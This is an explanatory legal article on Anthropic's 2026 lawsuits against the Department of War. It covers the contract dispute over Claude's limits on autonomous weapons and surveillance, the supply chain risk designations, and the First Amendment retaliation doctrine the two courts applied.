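# Anthropic's First Amendment Retaliation Claim Against the Department of War

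## The contract dispute, the government's measures and the two lawsuits

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* is the name of two lawsuits that the artificial intelligence company Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other in a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and can then write, analyze documents, produce code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The company had refused to let the American military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of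 War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label no American company had received before.

Both suits include a First Amendment retaliation claim, which alleges that the government harmed someone because of constitutionally protected speech. Anthropic argued that the measures were punishment for its public position on AI safety. The government answered that it had dropped Anthropic as a supplier over a contract term it considered essential. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (the San Francisco court) ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. Four weeks later, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for the government, with one of three judges dissenting.

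### The July 2025 contract and the usage restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers that can handle, for example, documents marked Top Secret. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), in which Judge Lin relied heavily on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The Department did not answer many of those statements, so the chronology is fairly solid, though it is mostly Anthropic's account.

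The $200 million was the maximum the Department could spend under the agreement. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the San Francisco case, the company was to help the Department find uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype service. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum.

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of its products. The government's version was looser than the civilian one and allowed uses such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute is mainly about these two restrictions, which the Department appears to have worked under without objection until the autumn of 2025. While they were in force, the Department's counterintelligence agency gave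 Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

A usage policy relies only on the customer's promise to follow it. Anthropic also sets technical limits by training its models to behave in certain ways and building in safeguards against uses it considers harmful. These limits became important in the Washington case.

### The "all lawful uses" term

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept a clause letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses." By Anthropic's account, the Department soon demanded the same terms for every current and future deployment. The company agreed to nearly all of this but kept the two usage restrictions.

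Anthropic objected to the two uses for somewhat different reasons. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons because it had never trained or tested Claude to fight without human oversight, and a mistake could kill people. It was also concerned about reliability in surveillance, where Claude might gather far more information than intended and so break civil liberties law by accident. But it added an argument about surveillance law and policy, that AI allows analysis on a scale Congress had not imagined when it wrote the existing surveillance statutes.

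*Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (Allyn, 2026) reported that Pentagon officials denied the fight was over weapons or surveillance and complained that a private company wanted to dictate how the government used technology in war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led much of the negotiation, later swore that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Department would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denied seeking any role in military operations and said it had offered contract language disclaiming one. Both sides seem to agree that Amodei told Michael that, if the talks failed, he would respect a decision to use another vendor and would help with an orderly handover. Michael did not dispute this in his declarations.

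On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that gave the Department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8, that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The contract term was thus general policy for all AI suppliers seven weeks before the government moved against Anthropic, which helps the government's case that it cared about the term itself. The timing does not explain why the government did more than buy from another supplier when Anthropic refused the term.

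By then the two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies. In early February Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things." In mid-February the news site Axios quoted an unnamed Department source as saying that the Department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk.

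Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. He also said that the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic has emphasized the tension between the two threats, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as indispensable.

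Amodei publicly gave the company's answer on February 26. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Department's request. He repeated the offer of a smooth transition to another provider.

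### The government's measures

**The Presidential Directive.** At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and said the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies that already depended on Claude, including the Department, had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during that time. The order applied well beyond the military. The San Francisco court gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website. Also that day, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for the rest of the government, removed Anthropic from its platforms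 and ended an agreement that had offered Claude to all three branches. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on March 2 that they were dropping Claude.

**The Hegseth Directive.** Hegseth followed at 5:14 p.m. with a post on X that ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and required the company to keep serving the Department for up to six months during the changeover. The post also said that, effective immediately, "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." This part of the directive is a secondary boycott, because it put pressure on Anthropic through third parties. Read literally, it meant that a defense contractor could not run its customer service chatbot on Claude, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the military.

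The secondary boycott was the harshest of the measures as written, but it turned out to have the least legal force. Neither Trump nor Hegseth had cited a statute. At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer told Lin that he knew of none that would authorize the boycott and agreed that the sentence announcing it had "absolutely no legal effect at all." The government still would not consent to a court order against it. Companies that read the post in the first days of March did not have the lawyer's assurance, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the measures.

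**The Section 3252 designation.** On March 3 Hegseth signed a formal determination under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement statute that applies only to the military. On the evening of March 4 Anthropic received the letter announcing it. In the letter, Hegseth concluded that Anthropic's products in the Department's "covered systems" presented a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but he did not describe the risk. The designation took effect immediately, had no end date, and covered existing and future products. Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the Department.

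Its reach was narrower than the Hegseth Directive suggested. At the March 24 hearing, the government's lawyer explained that it barred Anthropic from serving as a prime contractor or subcontractor on covered systems. A contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. It could even write software for a military system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary license.

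**The Section 4713 designation.** A second letter, dated and delivered at the same time as the first, relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the whole executive branch. According to Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), which opened the Washington case, Hegseth applied this determination to all the company's products and services covered by the statute and authorized every type of exclusion it allows, until he changed or ended the determination in writing. In practice, according to the D.C. Circuit's April summary, the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Department work. The contractors could still use Anthropic in their work for other customers. Amodei said on March 5 that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected, and the judges later quoted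 this against the company when they weighed its financial losses.

**The removal order.** The Department's chief information officer implemented the designations in a memorandum that the San Francisco court dates to March 5. The officer gave every part of the Department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and from the lists and marketplaces through which it buys technology. The officer also extended the prohibition to all current and future contracts with the defense industry.

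Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*, reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within hours of the breakdown. Nolan wrote that the agreement apparently lacked the contractual limits Anthropic had wanted, though OpenAI said that other contractual and technical safeguards would have the same effect.

### The two supply chain statutes

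The government can ordinarily exclude a contractor for misconduct or unreliability through suspension or debarment. Debarment is a long-term ban that comes with advance notice and a formal chance to object. Congress created the supply chain statutes as a faster way to exclude contractors in response to a more specific danger.

Section 3252 comes from a 2011 law. Congress was worried that the globalization of the computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The Department's first instructions for using the new power described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements." The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a covered system to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade its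 operation. A covered system is a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, for command of forces or as an integral part of a weapon.

Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force may use this power. They must first consult procurement or other relevant officials, then find in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They must then notify committees of Congress, and the notice must discuss the less intrusive measures they considered. Until December 2024 they also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress removed that requirement from the statute, but the Department's regulations still call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require them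 to warn the supplier beforehand.

The Secretary gains the power to take "covered procurement actions," which apply only to particular purchases. He may exclude a source from the competition for a covered system, or refuse to let a contractor on such a system subcontract to that source. The San Francisco court found nothing in Section 3252 that would let him keep a company from serving other agencies, or make contractors with no role in covered systems stop dealing with the company.

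Congress passed Section 4713 seven years later, as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Like the earlier statute, it aims to keep information technology that threatens national security out of government systems, but the head of any executive agency may use it, and its protection is not limited to national security systems. It also defines the risk more broadly. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the statute covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a covered product, maliciously plant unwanted functions in it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, in order to spy through it, block or disrupt it, or change how it works.

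The change from "an adversary" to "any person" is the difference most likely to matter for Anthropic, because an American company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to describe as an adversary but is plainly covered by "any person." Manipulating a system may also be broader than subverting it. Under either statute, though, the agency needs more than a supplier's refusal to sign a contract. It has to connect the supplier to a risk of sabotage or similar conduct.

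Section 4713 grants broader power but also gives suppliers more protection. Before making a determination, the agency head normally has to obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers, and give the supplier notice and an opportunity to respond. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may postpone the notice and the opportunity to respond, but must provide both as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. The Department used this shortened procedure against Anthropic, and the parties in the Washington case disputed whether the situation was urgent enough to justify it.

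### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic could not challenge both designations in one court. Under a companion provision, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, a supplier may challenge a Section 4713 action only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of receiving notice. Congress set no such rule for Section 3252, so a challenge to that designation had to start in a federal district court, where most suits against the government begin. Challenges to the Presidential Directive and the Hegseth Directive belonged there too. Anthropic therefore filed in both courts on the same day, and a victory in one could not by itself remove the designation under review in the other.

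The San Francisco suit was much the larger. Anthropic named eighteen federal agencies and offices as defendants, along with most of their heads, and brought five kinds of claim. Besides First Amendment retaliation, they were:

- **Due process.** The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and business without the notice and fair hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires.
- **Administrative Procedure Act, as to the designation.** Under this law courts may set aside agency actions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious," meaning without adequate reasons, and Anthropic said that Hegseth had gone beyond Section 3252, skipped its required steps and failed to explain himself.
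- **Excess of presidential power.** Neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Trump authority to order a government-wide ban on one company; lawyers call this an *ultra vires* claim, from the Latin for "beyond the powers."
- **Administrative Procedure Act, as to sanctions.** Agencies may impose penalties only where the law authorizes them, and Anthropic said that no law authorized these.

In the Washington case, the only respondents were the Department and Hegseth. Anthropic argued that the Section 4713 designation was a pretext for retaliation and repeated its due process claim. It also argued that the designation was arbitrary, lacked support in the record and went beyond what the statute allows.

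The cases followed different procedures, which affects what each ruling decided. In San Francisco, Anthropic first sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the parties' positions during a case. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that later relief cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. Lin's findings in March were therefore predictions about the merits. In August, she ruled on both sides' requests for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial that is available when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute. Law&Crime reported that Lin sided with Anthropic on everything except the claim about presidential power and some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

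The Washington case was a petition for review, which goes directly to a panel of appeals judges instead of a trial court. The judges examine the agency's decision largely on the documents the agency had before it. Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the designation during the case. The judges refused on April 8 without deciding whether the designation was lawful, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. They first ruled on the retaliation claim itself in their September decision.

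Most of the dates below come from two Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case histories, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for the San Francisco case and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for the Washington case. The date of the summary judgment hearing comes from Parloff (2026), *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which covered it live on July 30, though the Clearinghouse dates it July 27. The Ninth Circuit is the appeals court that reviews rulings from San Francisco. A rehearing *en banc* is a second hearing before all of an appeals court's active judges instead of a panel of three.

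| Date (2026) | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both | Anthropic files its complaint in San Francisco and its petition for review in Washington |
| March 26 | San Francisco court | Lin grants a preliminary injunction, on hold for seven days |
| April 2 | Ninth Circuit | The government appeals the injunction |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The panel denies a stay of the Section 4713 designation and speeds up the case |
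| April 27 | Ninth Circuit | The court pauses the appeal until the D.C. Circuit case is resolved |
| May 19 | D.C. Circuit | The panel hears argument |
| June 10 and 24 | San Francisco court | Anthropic, then the government, moves for summary judgment |
| July 30 | San Francisco court | Lin hears both motions |
| August 27 | San Francisco court | Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment on its First Amendment, due process and Administrative Procedure Act claims |
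| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The panel rejects Anthropic's challenge, 2–1 |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing *en banc* |

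## What a First Amendment retaliation claim must prove

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and it also limits how officials may use other powers, such as the power to fire, prosecute or refuse a contract, against people who have already spoken. The San Francisco court has to follow Ninth Circuit precedent, and in March Lin took her test for retaliation from that court's 2016 decision in *Arizona Students' Association v. Arizona Board of Regents*. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied it, a plaintiff must show that:

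1. it engaged in activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity; and
3. the activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in what the government did.

The D.C. Circuit words the test differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, required Anthropic to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took "materially adverse action" against it, and that the speech caused the action. Law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted the court's main First Amendment reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

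The change of wording makes little difference to the second element here. The Ninth Circuit's version is objective, so a company that keeps speaking can still satisfy it if an ordinary speaker would have been afraid to. The threshold is also low. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its opening brief in Washington, quoted an earlier D.C. Circuit opinion under which even failing to hold a birthday party for a public employee could be enough. It also relied on *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit found that a state attorney general's investigation of a media watchdog was a sufficient deterrent.

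The wording of the third element could matter. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff can start by showing that speech was one substantial motive among several, and the government must then prove that it would have acted anyway. As Katsas phrased the test, Anthropic itself had to prove causation. When the evidence of motive is mixed, a party may lose simply because it has the burden of proof.

### Mt. Healthy and the same-decision defense

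The two-stage approach to causation comes from Justice William Rehnquist's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher, had worked for the school board since 1966 but did not have tenure. In 1969 the local teachers' association elected him president, and there was some tension between the association and the board.

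From early 1970 Doyle also got into trouble that had nothing to do with the association. After another teacher slapped him during an argument, he refused to accept an apology and demanded punishment until the school suspended them both for a day. He quarreled with cafeteria workers over how much spaghetti they had given him. He referred to students as "sons of bitches" in a disciplinary complaint, and he made an obscene gesture at two girls who had disobeyed him. In February 1971, the principal sent teachers a memorandum about their dress and appearance. Doyle described its contents to a disc jockey at a Cincinnati radio station, who announced the dress code as news.

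About a month later the superintendent recommended that the board not rehire Doyle or nine other teachers, and the board agreed. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent wrote that Doyle had shown "a notable lack of tact" and gave two examples, the call to the radio station and the obscene gesture. The First Amendment barred the school from relying on the call but not on the gesture. The trial judge found that the call was protected speech and had played a "substantial part" in the decision, and ordered the board to reinstate Doyle with back pay.

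Rehnquist agreed with much of this. The board could have let Doyle go "for no reason whatever," but not for speaking. Rehnquist also accepted that the call was protected, since the board had not suggested that Doyle broke any established policy by making it. But he disagreed about what followed from the words "substantial part."

Rehnquist thought the trial judge's rule could leave a teacher better off for having spoken. Suppose a board is about to drop a teacher with a poor record, and shortly before the vote the teacher criticizes the board on the radio. The criticism may well make the members surer of their decision. If that were enough to make the decision unconstitutional, a teacher who expected to lose his job could save it by starting a public argument. Rehnquist concluded that the Constitution should leave the speaker no worse off than if he had kept quiet, but need not leave him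 better off.

He therefore split the burden of proof between Doyle and the board. Doyle first had to show that his conduct was protected and was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the board's decision. If he did, the board had to show that, more likely than not, it would have made the same decision without the call. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the same-decision defense and attributes the case's lasting importance to it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the new test. Doyle lost, and an appeals court affirmed the judgment for the board in 1982.

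The defense depends on what the government *would* have done. The trial judge had said that the board had independent reasons to refuse Doyle tenure, but Rehnquist could not tell whether the judge meant that the board could have dropped Doyle anyway or that it would have. Any school board can drop an untenured teacher, so evidence of that power proves very little. Lin made the same point against the Department in March, citing the Ninth Circuit's decision in *CarePartners v. Lashway* (2008).

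### But-for cause in Hartman and Nieves

A but-for cause is something without which an event would not have happened. Justice David Souter applied that standard to retaliation in the Supreme Court's *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a case about a government supplier that had campaigned publicly against an agency's choice of technology. That case resembles Anthropic's more closely than Doyle's does.

William Moore ran Recognition Equipment Inc., which made machines that could read several lines of an address at once. The Postal Service had given the company about $50 million to develop the technology, but Postal Service leaders were promoting nine-digit zip codes, which machines could read from a single line. Moore lobbied Congress for multiline scanning, testified before committees and hired a public relations firm, after the Postmaster General had allegedly asked him to be quiet. The Postal Service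 adopted multiline scanning in 1985 but then gave the order, worth between $250 million and $400 million, to a competitor.

Postal inspectors then investigated Moore and his company over alleged kickbacks and their role in the search for a new Postmaster General. A federal prosecutor brought criminal charges against them, and after six weeks of trial a judge acquitted them for a "complete lack of direct evidence." Moore sued the inspectors, alleging that they had engineered the prosecution to punish his lobbying. The Supreme Court's decision therefore concerned the prosecution and did not address whether giving the contract to someone else could also have been retaliation.

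Souter compared Moore's claim with an ordinary one, such as an employee's claim that his boss fired him for criticizing the government. In an ordinary claim, the official who resents the speech is also the one who acts. Evidence of the motive and the injury can be enough to suggest that one caused the other, and the official then has to show that he would have done the same anyway. In Moore's case, the inspectors allegedly held the grudge, but a prosecutor decided to charge him, and courts presume that prosecutors act properly. The Court therefore also required Moore to prove that the charges lacked probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis.

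*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) applied a similar rule to arrests. Police arrested Russell Bartlett at a winter sports festival in Alaska, and he said they did so because he had refused to talk to one officer and had challenged another. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a retaliatory motive and an injury were not enough, because the motive had to be the but-for cause of the injury. If the police had probable cause, the claim would generally fail. Roberts made an exception for plaintiffs with objective evidence that the police had not arrested others who behaved the same way but had not engaged in the same sort of speech.

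The probable-cause rules do not apply to Anthropic, because nobody arrested or prosecuted it. Its case looks more like the ordinary retaliation case Souter described, since Hegseth both wrote the February 27 post and signed the designations. But the exception in *Nieves* suggests that the most useful evidence would be how the Department treated a comparable supplier that refused the "all lawful uses" term and said nothing in public. Anthropic's claim would be very weak if the Department had designated that supplier too, and the government's defense would be very weak if the Department had simply bought from someone else. No such supplier seems to exist, because Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, so the courts have had to consider a hypothetical one.

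In San Francisco, the government's lawyers proposed a different comparison, arguing that none of the challenged actions would have occurred if Anthropic had agreed to the term. The court called this "the wrong question to ask." The government's claim may well be true, but it would show only that the refusal was a but-for cause, and an event can have more than one.

Suppose the Department would have designated only a company that both refused the term and criticized it in the press. The refusal and the criticism would then both be but-for causes, since Anthropic would have avoided designation by accepting the term or by refusing it quietly. Anthropic could still win. To establish the same-decision defense, the government must show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the term and remained silent.

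The government also has to show that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Evidence that the Department would have stopped using Claude does not prove that it would have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, let alone that Trump would have barred the company from every federal agency. Lin thought that if this had been only a contracting impasse, the Department would presumably have just stopped using Claude. The defense is therefore harder to prove for more severe measures, and easiest for the decision to stop buying from Anthropic, which the company accepts the Department was free to make.

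### Lawful acts done for a forbidden reason

The government can violate the Constitution by doing something it otherwise has every right to do. Souter explained in *Hartman* that official reprisal offends the Constitution because it "threatens to inhibit exercise of the protected right." He wrote that actions against a speaker might be "unexceptionable if taken on other grounds" and still violate the First Amendment when those grounds alone would not have prompted them.

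An official with wide discretion can hurt a critic without breaking any other law, for example by letting a contract expire, ordering an audit or turning down an application. If the First Amendment covered only acts that were already illegal for another reason, it would do little to stop this pressure, and people who depended on the government for their income would have the most reason to keep quiet. The Supreme Court held in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) that the government may not deny someone a benefit because of protected speech, even if the person had no right to the benefit. It extended similar protection to existing government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), while allowing for the government's interests as a customer.

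For this reason Anthropic could concede in Washington that the First Amendment does not entitle a company to a government contract, or to its preferred terms in one, and still bring a retaliation claim. The company objected to Hegseth's use of a national security power to punish it. Whether Congress had given him that power is a separate question, which the D.C. Circuit judges took up first. Katsas found that Section 4713 authorized the designation, so he had to decide whether Hegseth had made it for a forbidden reason. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the statute did not authorize it, and so, as Reason reported, she never reached the First Amendment.

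Evidence on one of the two questions also bears on the other, however. If the government had good grounds to see a security risk, it is easier to believe that it would have acted even without the speech. Weak grounds make the official reason look more like a pretext. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion about the risk, whereas Lin thought the measures went far beyond what the stated concern could justify. Those views were bound to influence how each saw the government's motive.

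### Compelled speech, viewpoint discrimination and government criticism

Compelled speech is a separate First Amendment violation from retaliation. It occurs when the government makes someone express a message they do not want to express. The demand itself is the violation, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that an official wanted revenge. The free speech group FIRE (2026), joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organizations, made both arguments in a brief supporting summary judgment for Anthropic. FIRE argued that Claude's design expresses its makers' values and that the Department had effectively demanded that Anthropic change them. It treated retaliation for Anthropic's speech as an independent violation, so a court could reject the theory about Claude's design and still find that Hegseth had punished Amodei's public statements.

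Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. It often accompanies retaliation, and Anthropic argued that Hegseth had penalized it for its views as well as for speaking. But retaliation does not require hostility to a particular opinion. An official who doesn't care what a contractor thinks about surveillance might still punish it for embarrassing him in the newspapers. Some of the evidence here points to that kind of motive. In a memorandum supporting the designations, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had been using its dispute with the Department for "brand-building" and publicity.

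The government is also allowed to answer its critics, even harshly. The leading recent case is *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022). David Wilson, an elected trustee of a public college, repeatedly criticized and sued his fellow trustees, and they formally censured him. He sued again, claiming retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the censure itself was not a materially adverse action. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that elected politicians should expect criticism and that the censure was also speech, by colleagues with as much right to speak as Wilson. The trustees had also imposed practical penalties, including a temporary bar on holding board offices, but those were no longer at issue.

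Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth's remarks about "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" would probably not support a retaliation claim on their own, but both men made them in posts that also ordered agencies to act. The orders are the alleged retaliation, and Anthropic uses the insults as evidence of motive. *Wilson* may also help the government less than it first appears, because Gorsuch left open the possibility that a reprimand alone could sometimes support a claim when officials direct it at students, employees or people who need a government license. A contractor arguably has more in common with them than with an elected trustee.

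### The elements in Anthropic's case

The First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert (2026) wrote in April, in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, that Anthropic's claim hinged on alleged punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its positions. The difference between expressing those positions and sticking to them is central to the dispute, because the government says it acted because the company refused to change its terms, while Anthropic says the government acted because of its speech.

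| What has to be shown | How it applies here | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Amodei publicly explained and defended the company's usage restrictions, and Anthropic argues that its position in the negotiations was speech as well. | In part: both courts treated the public advocacy as protected, but the government says the contracting position was conduct |
| Action that would deter an ordinary speaker | The government excluded Anthropic from military supply chains and ordered every agency to stop using its products. | No: the government did not dispute this element in San Francisco, and the D.C. Circuit found it plainly met |
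| Causal link | Hegseth ordered the designation the day after Amodei's public refusal, in a post that attacked both the company's rhetoric and its terms. | Yes: Lin found a link and the D.C. Circuit did not |
| Same-decision defense | The government says the refusal of the contract term was the real reason for its measures. | Yes: Lin rejected this in March, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the refusal was the cause |

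Motive is a question of fact, and judges often leave disputes over it for trial, so Lin's summary judgment in August is more striking than her prediction in March that Anthropic would probably succeed. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Lin said at the July 30 hearing that she believed the record had "gotten worse for the government." The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) quoted her August conclusion that the designation "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment."

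The precedents also differed between the two courts. Lin relied on *Hartman* for the rule that the burden shifts to the government, and FIRE cited both *Hartman* and *Wilson* in her court. Anthropic's opening brief in Washington does not cite *Hartman*, *Wilson*, *Mt. Healthy* or *Nieves*. The company took its three elements from *Media Matters* and supported them with other cases, including *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), on officials who use their power to punish speech, and *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), on whether bargaining with a government is speech. It argued that Hegseth's own words, Michael's memorandum and the severity of the designation proved causation. It did not argue in that brief that, once it had shown a retaliatory motive, the Department had to prove it would have made the designation even if the company had not spoken.

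## Which of Anthropic's words and acts are protected speech

The First Amendment protects speech much more strongly than conduct, and Anthropic had engaged in both before the government acted against it. Amodei had written publicly about AI safety and the negotiations, and Anthropic's staff had tried to persuade Department officials to keep the usage restrictions. The company had also refused to sign the "all lawful uses" term. Well before the dispute, it had decided what to train Claude to do and what customers could use it for.

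Whether Anthropic's refusal was protected speech is a hard question. In the part of its Washington brief about the supply chain statute, Anthropic wrote that "the parties' disagreement over contractual terms" had driven the designation, and that nobody could seriously dispute this. A few pages later it argued that Hegseth had retaliated against its speech. The two arguments are easy to reconcile if the company's position on the contract was itself speech. If the position was only a business decision, Anthropic had helped the government by conceding that something other than speech drove the designation.

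### Public statements about AI safety and the negotiations

Amodei's public statements are the easiest part of the claim. In its complaint, Anthropic traced its advocacy to well before the dispute. The company had backed bills in Congress on AI safety research. In June 2025 Amodei wrote a newspaper article against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In October he praised Trump's AI action plan but repeated his opposition to the moratorium and supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. His February 26 statement continued this advocacy and also described a negotiation that was still under way.

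The main authority for protecting such statements is *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which both Anthropic and Lin cited. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled for a church that had picketed near a Marine's funeral with hateful signs, because the signs addressed public issues. An essay on autonomous weapons is a much easier case. Katsas agreed, in the passage that Reason reprinted, that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI.

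Michael's complaint about "brand-building" does little to weaken the First Amendment protection for Amodei's statements. Speech can be protected even if the company profits from it, and *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) protected political criticism in a paid advertisement. Advertising that merely proposes a sale gets less protection, but Amodei was explaining why he would turn down a customer.

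At the July 30 hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that officials could treat speech as evidence of intent, Parloff reported. That is a better argument than denying that any of Anthropic's words or acts were speech. Harlow listed several facts that had made the Department wonder whether Anthropic was a partner or an adversary, including the company's disclosure of the negotiations and an internal directive that he said was hostile to the Department's leadership.

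In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use a defendant's words to prove his motive. Todd Mitchell had urged a group of young men to attack a white boy, and Wisconsin gave him a longer sentence because he had chosen the victim by race. By the same reasoning, if Amodei had said that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation it disapproved of, the Department could have acted on that statement as evidence of a danger.

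Amodei's statement revealed very little of that kind. He said that two uses were unsafe or wrong and offered to help the Department change suppliers. Michael Mongan, who represented Anthropic at the hearing, argued that a real saboteur would be unlikely to take a principled public stand on usage restrictions, and would instead promise whatever the Department wanted and then carry out the sabotage. If officials distrusted Anthropic simply because it had criticized them in the press, they were treating the criticism itself as the offense, rather than as evidence of something else.

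Harlow also said that Michael had questions about how Anthropic safeguarded classified details. Contractors have no First Amendment right to publish military secrets, but Michael's questions do not amount to a finding that Anthropic disclosed any.

### Petitioning the government

The First Amendment separately protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances." Anthropic argued in its complaint that it exercised this right when it told the Department its position on autonomous weapons and surveillance, explained its reasons and tried to change officials' minds. It cited Supreme Court decisions under which people may petition any department of government, not only Congress.

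The petition argument is useful mainly because it covers private conversations. In March, Lin relied on Anthropic's public statements and did not decide whether private contract negotiations alone could be protected. *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), a Supreme Court decision that neither Anthropic nor Lin discussed on this point, suggests that privacy should not matter. A teacher had complained to her principal in private about policies she considered racially discriminatory, and the Court unanimously held that she did not lose First Amendment protection by speaking privately.

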